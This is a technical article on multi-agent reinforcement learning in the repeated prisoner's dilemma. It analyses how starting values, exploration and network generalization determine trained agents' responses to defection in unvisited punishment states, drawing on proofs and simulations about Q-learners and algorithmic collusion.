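# What fixes a trained policy's behavior in punishment states it never visits

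## Why reward leaves responses to defection undetermined

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Agents trained this way often end up cooperating. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents using one standard method learn to cooperate under certain starting conditions. Many simulation studies of pricing software report the market equivalent of cooperation, which is prices well above the competitive level.

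The usual explanation of lasting cooperation is that nobody defects because the others would punish anyone who did. A trained agent has some response to defection, since its policy (the rule that assigns an action to each situation) covers situations that never come up. But once the agents cooperate reliably, training no longer includes experience of what follows a defection. A punishment state is a situation that arises only after someone has defected and in which an agent could make the defector worse off. States that occur when the trained agents follow their policies are on-path, and all others are off-path. The punishment states of a cooperating pair are off-path, so the reward the pair earns carries no information about them.

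### The game and its strategies

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which this happens. In every round, two players simultaneously cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does, and 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. A reward *k* rounds ahead has weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The examples below use the payoffs from *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021): R = 4, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1, with γ = 0.9. Mutual cooperation forever is then worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 to each player.

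A player with one round of memory sees only the last pair of moves, so it can be in four states: CC, CD, DC and DD. The player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated and the other defected". A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, so there are sixteen such policies. The table shows the best-known ones. Its last two columns describe two copies of the same policy that cooperate until an experimenter makes one of them defect for one round.

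| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Play after the forced defection | Defector's total (40 if undisturbed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | no cooperation to disturb | – |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | mutual defection forever | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | the two take turns defecting forever | 31.6 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | one round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 39.3 |
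| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | cooperation at once | 42 |

Pavlov is also called win-stay, lose-shift because it repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and changes it after a bad one (P or S).

Usui and Ueda checked all sixteen policies to find which are optimal against a copy of themselves. Always defect is optimal at any discount factor, grim trigger when γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), here 0.4, and Pavlov when γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), here about 0.67. Tit-for-tat is optimal only when the parameters balance exactly. After a defection, its copies take turns exploiting each other, and either would do better by not retaliating. However, this result applies to policies that are optimal in all four states, and reward does not push a learner that visits only one of them to be optimal in the other three.

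### What the two main learning rules use

Q-learning stores a Q-value for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking that action there. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, the agent makes one change:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it tries another action. In the tabular version, each state-action pair has its own entry. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) adds a separate line to the update rule to make explicit that every entry except the one for the current state and action keeps its old value.

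Suppose two tabular learners have reached mutual cooperation and no longer explore. The state is CC and the action is C in every round, so each learner updates only one of the eight entries in its table. Bertrand and colleagues show in the last phase of their proof that this entry converges to R/(1 − γ), which is 40 here. Of the other seven entries, only the value of defecting at CC affects what the agents do, and it must stay below the value of cooperating. The six entries for CD, DC and DD could hold any numbers without changing the agents' behavior. Each keeps the value from its last update, or its starting value if it was never updated.

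Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, making actions more probable when good rewards followed them. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the parameters after an episode of play by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_t G_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, G_t is the discounted reward from round *t* onward, and η is a step size. The sum runs over the rounds that took place. A state that did not occur in the episode contributes no term, so if each state has parameters of its own, the policy at CD stays where it was. In a neural network the states share parameters and the policy at CD may well move, but as a by-product of learning at CC, with no reward earned at CD to steer it. A common refinement removes even the learning at CC. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone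 Enforcing the Cartel?*, train language models with a variant that measures each action's return against the average of a group of parallel sessions. If every session in the group consists of unbroken cooperation, all the returns are equal, the differences are zero and nothing changes.

### Equal reward, different policies

This does not depend on the learning rule. If any two policies that cooperate at CC start there, the state stays CC, each player earns 4 a round, and the total is 40. Eight of the sixteen policies cooperate at CC, so the reward is the same for all eight, although each has a different set of responses off the path.

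The eight policies respond very differently to a defection. Suppose two copies of the same policy play each other and one is forced to defect once. With two of the policies, the players return to cooperation at once, and the defector earns 42, compared with the 40 it would have earned by cooperating. With two others, the defector keeps defecting while its partner keeps cooperating, and the defector earns 60. With tit-for-tat and one related policy, the players take turns defecting, and the defector earns 31.6. With Pavlov, the defector earns a fraction of a point less than 40, and with grim trigger it earns less than 20. An agent that scores a perfect 40 in training might belong to any of these groups.

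Such agents are in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Every player acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play, but they may be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, point out that players who learn only from observed play never receive evidence against such a mistake. A Q-learner's value for defecting at CC works as a belief of this kind. If two agents would cooperate in every state and each has a stored value of 30 for defection, they will keep cooperating even though either could earn 60 by always defecting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, suggest, as an interpretation rather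 than a theorem, that tabular pricing agents also reach a self-confirming equilibrium.

### Retaliation, forgiveness and incoherence

Researchers cannot tell from ordinary play which off-path policy an agent has, so they use a forced-deviation test. They freeze the trained agents, make one of them defect, usually for one round, then let its policy resume and record what the others do. Tran and Yu add a control by cloning the running game, forcing the deviation in only one copy, and giving both copies the same random seeds. Apart from some noise in running the models, the copies then differ only because of the deviation.

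*Retaliation* is a response to defection that lowers the defector's payoff and does not equally follow a favorable surprise. *Forgiveness* is continued cooperation after a defection, or a return to cooperation that leaves the defector no worse off. *Incoherence* is a response that has no orderly relation to what the other agent did, or that varies arbitrarily between training runs. All three terms describe behavior, regardless of its cause. An agent whose entries at CD, DC and DD happen to favor D has the same policy as grim trigger, and a single test of it will show retaliation whether or not training did anything to produce it.

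That is why the definition of incoherence refers to training runs. If coin flips set the three off-path actions, each of the eight policies is equally likely, and in half of all runs two copies of the resulting policy will make a forced defector worse off. One pair that punishes is therefore weak evidence, but fifty independently trained pairs that all punish would be much stronger evidence.

There are other reasons why a defection or price cut right after the deviation does not establish retaliation. One is that following the deviation may be profitable in itself. In the pricing game that most of this literature uses, two sellers choose prices and the cheaper one attracts more customers, though not all of them. Tran and Yu calculate that a seller who cares only about current profit, and so has no motive to punish, still follows a rival's price cut by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut. A response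 must exceed this amount to count as punishment. The problem is worse in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the best single-round reply to any action, so an agent that has learned nothing about the future will defect at CD and in every other state.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that pricing agents start price wars after a rival raises its price, not only after it cuts. A rival's price increase benefits the agent, so a price war that follows both is hard to read as an answer to being undercut. But as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a trigger strategy in a repeated game may react to any departure from the agreed path, including a price increase. Responding to both therefore does not by itself show that nothing deters undercutting, though it does fail the definition of retaliation used here. Checking whether an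 agent also punishes deviations that benefit it requires a game with more than two actions or a pair that starts from mutual defection, because a partner who already cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma can only deviate by defecting.

A forced defection can be followed by a costly response and a return to cooperation even when the policies are not in equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues show this with a two-price version of the pricing game, which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each policy is written as a firm's actions at CC, CD, DC and DD, with the firm's own previous action first. Firm 1 plays CCDC and firm 2 plays CDCC. If firm 1 is forced to defect, the next round finds firm 1 at DC and firm 2 at CD, and both defect. Both are then at DD and cooperate again. With the payoffs of that game, firm 1 loses by the episode whenever the discount factor is above 0.27, so the response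 looks like punishment. But if firm 2 is forced to defect instead, firm 1 is at CD and cooperates, so firm 2 could defect in every round without meeting a response. Part of the apparent punishment in the first test also came from firm 1's own policy, which defects again at DC. A forced-deviation test therefore has to put each agent in both roles, and ideally has to try deviations longer than one round.

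### Four kinds of unfamiliar state

"Off-path" covers several different histories, and they leave different things behind in the policy.

The agent never visits some states during training. Two copies of one deterministic policy that start from CC or DD always make the same move, so without exploration neither CD nor DC can occur. A tabular learner's response in those states therefore stays at its starting value.

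The agent has visited other states **a few times**, too few for its estimates to settle. Q-learning converges to the correct values against a fixed partner if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, but a few tries can leave two actions ranked wrongly. Usui and Ueda observed this when they trained a Q-learner against grim trigger. The learner's first defection makes the partner defect permanently, so the learner can try defecting at CC only once within a run. With γ lowered to 0.2, the best reply is to always defect, and the true value of defecting at CC is 6.25. But with starting values of zero and a learning rate of 0.2, the single update raises the estimate to only 1.2, while the estimate for cooperating keeps growing as long as the learner cooperates. The learner settled on grim trigger instead of always defecting. It learned to always defect when Usui and Ueda gave the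 partner a 1 percent chance of error, which lets cooperation restart.

A third group consists of states the agent **visited early, against partners who behaved differently**. The agent may have visited these states often, but its values for them reflect how its partner used to behave. Early in training the agents explore heavily, and defection is always the better choice against a partner who moves at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that in their two-price game grim trigger can be an equilibrium only once the exploration rate falls below about 0.52, and Pavlov only once it falls below about 0.29. Some training schemes build in such a phase. Bertrand and colleagues, for example, trained their neural-network agents against a random opponent for 500 iterations before letting them play themselves. Values can also be out of date because each Q-learning update uses the agent's current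 estimate of the next state's value. If the agent last updated its value for cooperating at CD when its estimate for CC was still low, it will continue to undervalue returning to cooperation.

Some inputs are impossible under the rules, such as a rival's price below the lowest one the game allows. A policy stored as a table has no row for that price, but a neural network still outputs an action for it.

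The standard vocabulary for these distinctions comes from work on single agents and divides the states differently. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) test a network on altered versions of a video game and sort states by the trained policy. On-policy states are those the agent encounters with more than negligible probability when it follows that policy from the start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach. Unreachable states are valid configurations of the game that no policy reaches. Witty and colleagues leave training history out of the definitions so that an evaluator without access to the training records can apply them. They note that the agent may therefore have visited an off-policy state during training without the evaluator knowing. Because "off-policy" covers states that were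 never visited, rarely visited or visited early in training, a reader cannot tell which of the three a result about off-policy behavior concerns.

With two agents, a punishment state has to count as reachable if some pair of policies leads to it. If the partner were instead treated as a fixed part of the environment that always cooperates, no policy of the agent's could lead to CD, and CD would count as unreachable. But the rules allow the partner to defect, and a forced-deviation test makes it do so. When both policies can vary, all four states of the prisoner's dilemma are reachable, and only inputs that the rules exclude are unreachable.

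## Proofs for tabular learners: the starting values become the punishment

Bertrand and colleagues prove that two tabular Q-learners can move from constant defection to steady cooperation. The agents end up with Pavlov, a strategy that answers a defection with one round of defection and then returns to cooperation. The proof tracks every table entry that changes along the way, and the entries that produce the answering defection keep the values they had before training.

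The proof concerns self-play, in which two copies of one agent act from a single shared table. After a lone defection, the defector looks up DC and its partner looks up CD. Only the first copy's experience updates the table. The discount factor must exceed (T − R)/(R − P), the threshold above which Pavlov is an equilibrium.

### Three conditions and three phases

The simpler version of the theorem covers agents that never explore. The starting policy is to defect in all four states, play begins at DD, and the starting values satisfy three conditions:

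$$\text{(i)}\quad \frac{P}{1-\gamma} < Q(DD,C)$$

$$\text{(ii)}\quad Q(DD,C) < L < Q(CC,C)\ \text{ and }\ Q(DD,D) < Q(CC,C), \quad\text{where } L = \frac{P+\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}$$

$$\text{(iii)}\quad Q(CC,C) < \frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

Each bound is the value of repeating a fixed pattern of play forever. P/(1 − γ) is the value of constant mutual defection, R/(1 − γ) is the value of constant mutual cooperation, and L is the value of alternating between the two, beginning with mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call starting values that meet the conditions "optimistic enough", but the optimism is modest, because the value of cooperating at DD must exceed that of constant mutual defection, while no value for cooperating at DD or CC may exceed that of constant mutual cooperation.

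At first both copies defect at DD in every round, so Q(DD,D) is the only entry that changes. Its distance from P/(1 − γ) is multiplied by 1 − α(1 − γ) each round. Under condition (i), Q(DD,C) is above that limit, so Q(DD,D) eventually drops below Q(DD,C) and the copies start to cooperate at DD. The resulting policy, which Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift, cooperates after mutual defection and defects in the other three states.

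When the copies cooperate at DD, they move to CC. Defecting still has the higher value at CC, so they defect and return to DD. While they alternate between the two states, only Q(DD,C) and Q(CC,D) are updated. Q(CC,D) approaches L, which is below Q(CC,C) by condition (ii), so defecting eventually has the lower value at CC. The proof must also rule out a return to constant defection before this happens. As long as Q(CC,D) is above Q(CC,C), each update moves Q(DD,C) toward R + γQ(CC,D), which is larger than Q(DD,D) under the conditions, so cooperating keeps the higher value at DD.

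From then on, the copies cooperate in every round and only Q(CC,C) changes. Condition (iii) ensures that it started below R/(1 − γ), so it rises toward that limit and stays above Q(CC,D). Each of these phases takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

Two copies of one table that start at DD always make the same move, so they never visit CD or DC and never update the four entries for those states. The update rule does not use these entries either, because it takes the maximum only over the next state, which is always DD or CC. The assumption that the agents start out defecting everywhere therefore fixes their final policy at CD and DC, while at DD and CC it only describes where learning begins.

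The agents learn only half of Pavlov, though Bertrand and colleagues describe them as learning the strategy and do not dwell on the difference. The agents learn to cooperate after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection (DD) because they spend time in both states. Cooperating after DD is the forgiving part of Pavlov. The punishing part, defection at CD, was already set by the table's starting values.

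### What one defection earns under four different tables

This numerical example is not in the paper, but it follows from the proof. Let the payoffs be T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with γ = 0.8. Constant mutual defection is then worth 5, the alternating sequence 9.44 and constant cooperation 15. The starting values are Q(DD,C) = 8, Q(DD,D) = 9, Q(CC,C) = 12 and Q(CC,D) = 13, which meet all the conditions. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows.

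| Rounds | Play | Changes in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | mutual defection | Q(DD,D) falls from 9 to 7.95, below Q(DD,C) |
| 16–21 | mutual cooperation and mutual defection in turn | Q(CC,D) falls from 13 to 11.70, below Q(CC,C); Q(DD,C) rises from 8 to 9.35 |
| 22 onward | mutual cooperation | Q(DD,C) rises once more, to 9.68; Q(CC,C) then climbs from 12 toward 15 |

The entries for CD and DC don't affect this run. Whatever their values, the copies end up cooperating and get the same rewards in every round. Of the four ways to order the actions in those two states, only preferring defection in both satisfies the theorem's assumption about the starting policy. Suppose an experimenter then freezes all the learned values and forces one copy to defect once at CC. The table below gives the defector's discounted total from that round on, which would have been 15 if it had cooperated.

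| Action at CD | Action at DC | Play after the forced defection | Defector's total if it then follows the table | Most a defector could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | one round of mutual defection, then cooperation (Pavlov) | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| C | C | cooperation at once (always cooperate) | 16 | 20 |
| C | D | the defector exploits its partner forever | 20 | 20 |
| D | C | the two take turns exploiting each other forever | 11.1 | 14.4 |

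Each total is the discounted sum of the defector's payoffs. With D in both states, the defector earns 4, then 1 in the round of mutual defection, then 3 in every later round, which gives 4 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 15 = 14.4. With D at CD and C at DC, it earns 4 in every other round and 0 in the rounds between, which gives 4/(1 − 0.64) = 11.1.

In the last column, the defector no longer has to return to the shared table and instead plays its best sequence of moves against a partner who follows the table. Only the partner's action at CD then matters. If the partner defects there, no sequence that begins with a defection earns more than 14.4, but if it cooperates, defecting in every round earns 20. Whether defection is profitable in this example therefore depends on which is larger, Q(CD,C) or Q(CD,D), and training never updates either value.

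The copies' estimate of the value of defecting at CC, Q(CC,D), stops at 11.70 in all four cases, although a lone defection earns between 11.1 and 20. The copies learned this estimate only from rounds in which both defected at CC and earned 1 each, never from a round in which one defected alone and earned 4. In the two cases where the partner cooperates at CD, this false estimate keeps the agents in a self-confirming equilibrium.

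A forced-deviation test on the Pavlov table would show a response that leaves the defector 0.6 worse off and ends after one round. In this example, cooperation arises in the same round and lasts just as long when the table contains no threat, so the threat does not sustain cooperation, though an observer might conclude from the test that it does.

Repeating the training would not correct the observer's mistake either. If fifty pairs agree, chance is an unlikely explanation, but pairs that all start from a policy of constant defection will all punish because they share a starting table. To tell inherited punishment from learned punishment, the experimenter has to vary the starting values at CD and DC between runs.

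### Where the starting values come from

The experimenter sets a tabular learner's starting values directly. For agents whose starting values are harder to control, Bertrand and colleagues suggest a preliminary run in which both copies choose at random. Because a random partner's choices don't depend on the last round, every state gets the same pair of values. The value of defecting is a defector's average payoff divided by 1 − γ, and the value of cooperating is lower by the average amount that cooperating gives up in a single round. With the example's payoffs, defecting is worth 12.5 and cooperating 11.5 in all four states.

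A pair that starts from these values plays Pavlov after 22 rounds, again with a learning rate of 0.1. Its defection at CD is left over from the preliminary run, where the partner moved at random. Defection is the best reply to such a partner, and there is no point in punishing a partner who can't learn from it. This learned response persists because self-play without exploration never returns to CD.

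These starting values also break condition (ii) twice: Q(DD,C) is 11.5, above its limit of 9.44, and Q(DD,D) is larger than Q(CC,C). The conditions are sufficient for Pavlov, but at least with these payoffs, only the lower bounds on Q(DD,C) and Q(CC,C) look necessary. Bertrand and colleagues ran their algorithm from several starting tables and report that the agents don't reach Pavlov if any one of the conditions fails, which is too strong as a general rule. In the example, a Q(DD,C) below 5 keeps the copies defecting forever, because Q(DD,D) never drops below 5. Lowering Q(CC,C) to 9 leaves them alternating forever, because Q(CC,D) levels off at 9.44. But raising Q(CC,C) to 16 and Q(CC,D) to 17, which breaks condition (iii), causes only one relapse into mutual defection before cooperation becomes permanent.

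These conditions all concern CC and DD and determine whether the copies come to cooperate. The values at CD and DC set what would happen to a defector.

### How much exploration the inherited ordering survives

The second version of the theorem lets each copy explore by taking its lower-valued action with probability ε in every round, so CD and DC do occur. It keeps the conditions on starting values and requires ε to be small enough for Pavlov to remain an equilibrium. For an acceptable failure probability δ, if the learning rate α is at most C log(1/ε)/log(1/δ) for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copies reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the copies learn Pavlov, and copies that play lose-shift cooperate only in every other round.

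The proof works by showing that a few exploratory moves cannot disturb the table enough to change the course of learning. Call a round exploratory if at least one copy takes its lower-valued action. The supporting lemma considers the first phase, in which the copies defect at DD, and supposes that at most *k* of its rounds are exploratory. All Q-values lie between S/(1 − γ) and T/(1 − γ), so one update moves an entry by at most α(T − S)/(1 − γ). An exploratory round can cause two updates outside the entry Q(DD,D), one in the round itself and one in the next round, when the copies are in an unusual state. No other entry can therefore move by more than

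$$\frac{2k\,\alpha\,(T-S)}{1-\gamma}$$

In the worst case the value of defecting falls by this amount and the value of cooperating rises by the same amount. If *g* is the smallest starting gap between the two at CC, CD and DC, defecting is certain to keep the higher value in all three states when

$$k < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{4\,\alpha\,(T-S)}$$

The lemma as Bertrand and colleagues state it has a 2 in place of the 4, but their proof supports only the 4.

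In the example the gap at CC is 1, and suppose the gaps at CD and DC are too. With a learning rate of 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.2/(4 × 0.001 × 4) = 12.5, so the initial ordering is guaranteed to last twelve exploratory rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1 it is 0.125, so the ordering is not guaranteed to last even one round. These figures assume the worst case, in which every update moves an entry in the harmful direction as far as the range of possible values allows, so the ordering will usually last longer.

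The proof allows at most twelve exploratory rounds in the whole phase. At a learning rate of 0.001, the lemma needs about 3,400 rounds to guarantee that the copies have switched to cooperating at DD. For the chance of staying within *k* exploratory rounds out of *N*, the proof uses the lower bound 1 − 2^N(2ε)^(k+1). With these numbers the bound is above zero only if ε is below about 10⁻⁷⁹, so it is useless at any exploration rate that people use. But the bound is much looser than the argument requires. A direct binomial calculation shows that with ε = 0.001 the copies stay within twelve exploratory rounds about 98 percent of the time. With ε = 0.01 they would average more than sixty, and the guarantee would no longer hold. A similar lemma covers the move from lose-shift to Pavlov, and its exploratory rounds shrink the same gaps at CD and DC.

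Bertrand and colleagues also tested the theorem by simulation, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Cooperation became more likely as both rates fell, and it did not appear at ε = 0.2.

The lemma preserves the punishment by limiting how much the agents learn at CD and DC. It does not show that they learn which action is best there. With much more exploration they could, and the four tables would then fare differently. Against a partner who plays Pavlov, defecting at CD is worth 13 and cooperating there is worth 10.4, so experience would confirm the ordering set by the starting values. The other three tables would not hold up. If the partner cooperates at CD, a lone defection at CC earns 16 or 20, which is more than 15. With D at CD and C at DC, the injured copy earns 11.1 by retaliating and would earn 15 by cooperating.

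This is Usui and Ueda's result applied to the four tables, since Pavlov is the only one of the four on their list of equilibria. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives the same list (always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov) for learners that rarely explore. It uses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. It also calculates how much a grim-trigger learner values defection over cooperation at CD, DC and DD. As exploration becomes rare, this difference approaches c, the payoff the learner keeps by not cooperating with a partner who is about to defect. Even a fully learned punishment can therefore depend on the single-round payoff alone.

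Confirmation is also slow. When Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner with 1 percent exploration against a fixed Pavlov partner, it learned Pavlov, but its value for cooperating at CD converged much more slowly than its other values. As the agent learns to defect at CD, it tries cooperating there less often.

### Limits of the proof

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis, and the argument about untouched entries also depends on self-play. Suppose the two players in the example have separate tables, identical except that the second player's Q(DD,D) starts at 9.2 instead of 9. The first player begins to cooperate in round 16, while the second is still defecting. Even without exploration, the next state is CD for one and DC for the other, and both start to update entries that identical copies would never reach.

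Sharing a table also distorts what the copies learn from exploration. In the example with C at both CD and DC, a lone defection is worth 16. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, only the first copy explores, Q(CC,C) has already reached 15, and Q(DC,C) starts at 13. After twenty lone defections, Q(CC,D) passes 15, and defecting becomes the higher-valued action at CC. But the other copy acts from the same table, so both now defect. The reward is 1 instead of 4, and this single update lowers Q(CC,D) to 14.4. A learner with its own table could have kept exploiting its partner until the partner's table changed.

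For separate tables, there is no comparable theorem about which policy a given start leads to. Bertrand and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which such agents moved between several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time. The closest formal result concerns whether the start matters at all in the long run. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) prove that if two learners with separate tables never stop exploring and their learning rate is small enough, every pair of strategies that are each a best reply to some strategy will keep recurring, whatever the starting values. This happens because random exploration eventually produces a long stretch of play that looks as if the partner followed some other strategy, and the learner adapts to it. They conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair of strategies also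 becomes independent of the start.

Forgetting of this kind can take longer than any realistic training run. At a discount factor of 0.8, the formula in their proof requires a learning rate below about 0.00003, while their simulations use rates from 0.01 to 0.2. The simulations compared ten starting tables for each setting. When learning was slow and exploration was rare, the time shares still differed by starting table after 200 million rounds. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues requires the same slow learning and rare exploration, so cooperation is provable in the settings where the starting values last longest. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, reports a similar contrast for separate learners in a game where cooperating always gives a higher payoff. Of 1,000 pairs that started with Pavlov's ordering, 999 kept it when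 exploration began at 2 percent, and none did when it began at 100 percent.

The proof also covers only two actions and one round of memory. In larger games, copies of one table would leave even more of the policy untouched, for the same reason that they never reach CD or DC. With *n* actions there are n² possible last rounds, and identical copies that start from equal moves can reach only the *n* in which both moved alike. In a pricing game with fifteen prices, 210 of the 225 states would keep their starting values. With two actions and two rounds of memory, the copies can reach four of the sixteen states. More memory also allows more kinds of punishment, and *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) shows that strategies with two rounds of memory can also be equilibria of learning. The theorem does not establish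 which of them a given starting table would lead to, or whether the agents would learn to cooperate at all.

The most important restriction is that the proofs apply only to tabular learners. Bertrand and colleagues also obtained Pavlov from agents with neural networks, where learning at CC and DD can change the values at CD too.

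## Theory for neural networks: how learning in visited states spreads to unvisited ones

In a table, the entry for an unvisited state keeps its starting value, and the proofs for tabular learners depend on that. A neural network computes every output from one set of parameters, so an update after mutual cooperation also changes the output for the state in which the partner has just defected. The agent gets no feedback on that second change. Its size and direction depend on the network's architecture, how the last moves are encoded, and whether the starting values were too high or too low.

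### The first-order rule

Let θ be the parameters of a network that estimates Q-values, and let δ be the error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule. After action *a* in state *s*, a tabular learner adds αδ to only the entry for *s* and *a*. A network instead adds αδ∇Q(s,a) to θ, where the gradient ∇Q(s,a) gives the sensitivity of Q(s,a) to each parameter.

When the parameters change slightly, any other output changes by roughly its own gradient times that change. For another state s̄ and action ā, this gives

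$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\;\approx\;\alpha\,\delta\,k,\qquad k=\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

The factor *k* is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two outputs depend on the parameters. It is zero when the outputs share no parameters and negative when parameter changes that raise one output lower the other. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives the rule to explain why Q-values in deep networks sometimes grow without limit. In a table, *k* is 1 between an entry and itself and 0 between different entries, so the tabular rule is a special case. If the Q-values are linear in fixed input features, the rule is exact and *k* never changes. In a deep network, the rule omits terms of order α², and *k* changes as the parameters change.

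Achiam and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a network raises the values of actions missing from its data, and those inflated values then enter the targets for other states. Two cooperating agents would correct only some of these errors. If learning at CC raises the value of defecting there above the value of cooperating, the agent defects and learns from the result. If learning at CC changes a value at CD, the change goes uncorrected, because the agent never returns to CD and its updates at CC do not use that value. The response to a defection can therefore keep shifting as long as training produces errors at CC, an effect related to what single-agent research calls policy churn.

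### Starting values that are too low or too high

Suppose that the agents cooperate in every round and that the values at CC start at *q*. The first error is then R − (1 − γ)q, which is positive if *q* is below R/(1 − γ), the true value of constant cooperation, and negative if it is above. Positive errors raise every output whose *k* with cooperating at CC is positive, and negative errors lower those outputs.

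Networks usually start with outputs near zero. Rashid, Peng and colleagues point out in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) that when rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest value an action can have. All the payoffs in the examples so far are zero or more, so such a network's first errors would be positive. Subtracting 6 from each of the payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1 would leave the players' incentives unchanged but make zero the highest possible value, so the first errors would be negative.

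The sign matters because the agent takes whichever action has the higher value at CD. A typical deep Q-network has shared inner layers and one output per action, so cooperating at CC mainly changes the output for cooperation. With a positive *k*, positive errors raise Q(CD,C) and favor forgiving a defection, while negative errors lower it and favor defecting. But an agent whose values start too high will usually also try defecting at CC, which lowers the output for defection. The response at CD then depends on which output falls further.

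An experimenter can give a network optimistic starting values by raising the bias, or constant term, of its last layer. Rashid and colleagues tried this with ten networks on a simple curve-fitting task, setting the bias to 3. After the networks had fitted a few data points, their outputs elsewhere moved away from 3 and differed widely between networks. Rashid and colleagues therefore keep the optimism outside the network, as a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. If the outputs at CD behaved like those of the ten networks, the response to a defection would be incoherent.

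### How a network can lose an inherited punishment

The following example is not from any of these papers, but it shows what the rule does to the tabular proof. Take the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 with γ = 0.8, and the starting values that led two tabular copies to Pavlov: 8 for cooperating and 9 for defecting at DD, 12 and 13 at CC. Now compute the values from three weights per action instead of storing them. Code C as 1 and D as 0, and let

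$$Q(s,C)=8+2\,x_{\text{own}}+2\,x_{\text{other}},\qquad Q(s,D)=9+2\,x_{\text{own}}+2\,x_{\text{other}}$$

These formulas reproduce the four starting values and give 10 for cooperating and 11 for defecting at CD and DC. The agents initially defect in every state, as the proof requires.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the copies defect at DD for fifteen rounds, as they did with the table. Both inputs are zero at DD, so only the constant term for defection changes, from 9 to 7.95. All four states share that term, so the value of defecting falls in each of them. It falls below the value of cooperating at DD (7.95 against 8), at CC (11.95 against 12) and at CD (9.95 against 10). From round 16, the copies cooperate in every state. Further learning at CC widens the gap, and cooperating at CD ends up worth about 12.2, against 9.95 for defecting.

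The pair trained with a table learned Pavlov, while the pair trained with weights learns to always cooperate. Both pairs settle into permanent cooperation during training, but only Pavlov makes defection unprofitable. Coding the moves as +1 and −1, or C as 0 and D as 1, changes the timing, but the pair with weights still learns to always cooperate.

No choice of these weights can represent Pavlov. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is linear in the two inputs, so its values at CC and DD have the same sum as its values at CD and DC. If it is positive at CC and DD, it must also be positive at CD or DC, where Pavlov defects. A network with a hidden layer doesn't have this restriction, and the neural-network agents of Bertrand and colleagues did learn Pavlov, but they had first trained against a random opponent, which gave them experience at CD. Even when a network can represent Pavlov,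 learning at CC and DD still pushes CD toward cooperation where *k* is positive.

### Four encodings of the same game

The next example, also an illustration and not a published result, isolates the effect of the input encoding. A policy cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the score *z* is a bias plus a weighted sum of the agent's own last move and the other player's last move. The bias and both weights start at zero. The agent plays only at CC, where it earns a reward for cooperating and nothing for defecting.

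For this policy, the REINFORCE update after a cooperative move is ηG(1 − p) times the input, where *p* is the current probability of cooperating. The bias counts as a weight on an input that always equals 1. Every update therefore points in the same direction, so each weight grows in proportion to its input at CC. After training, the score in any state is proportional to the dot product of that state's inputs with those of CC.

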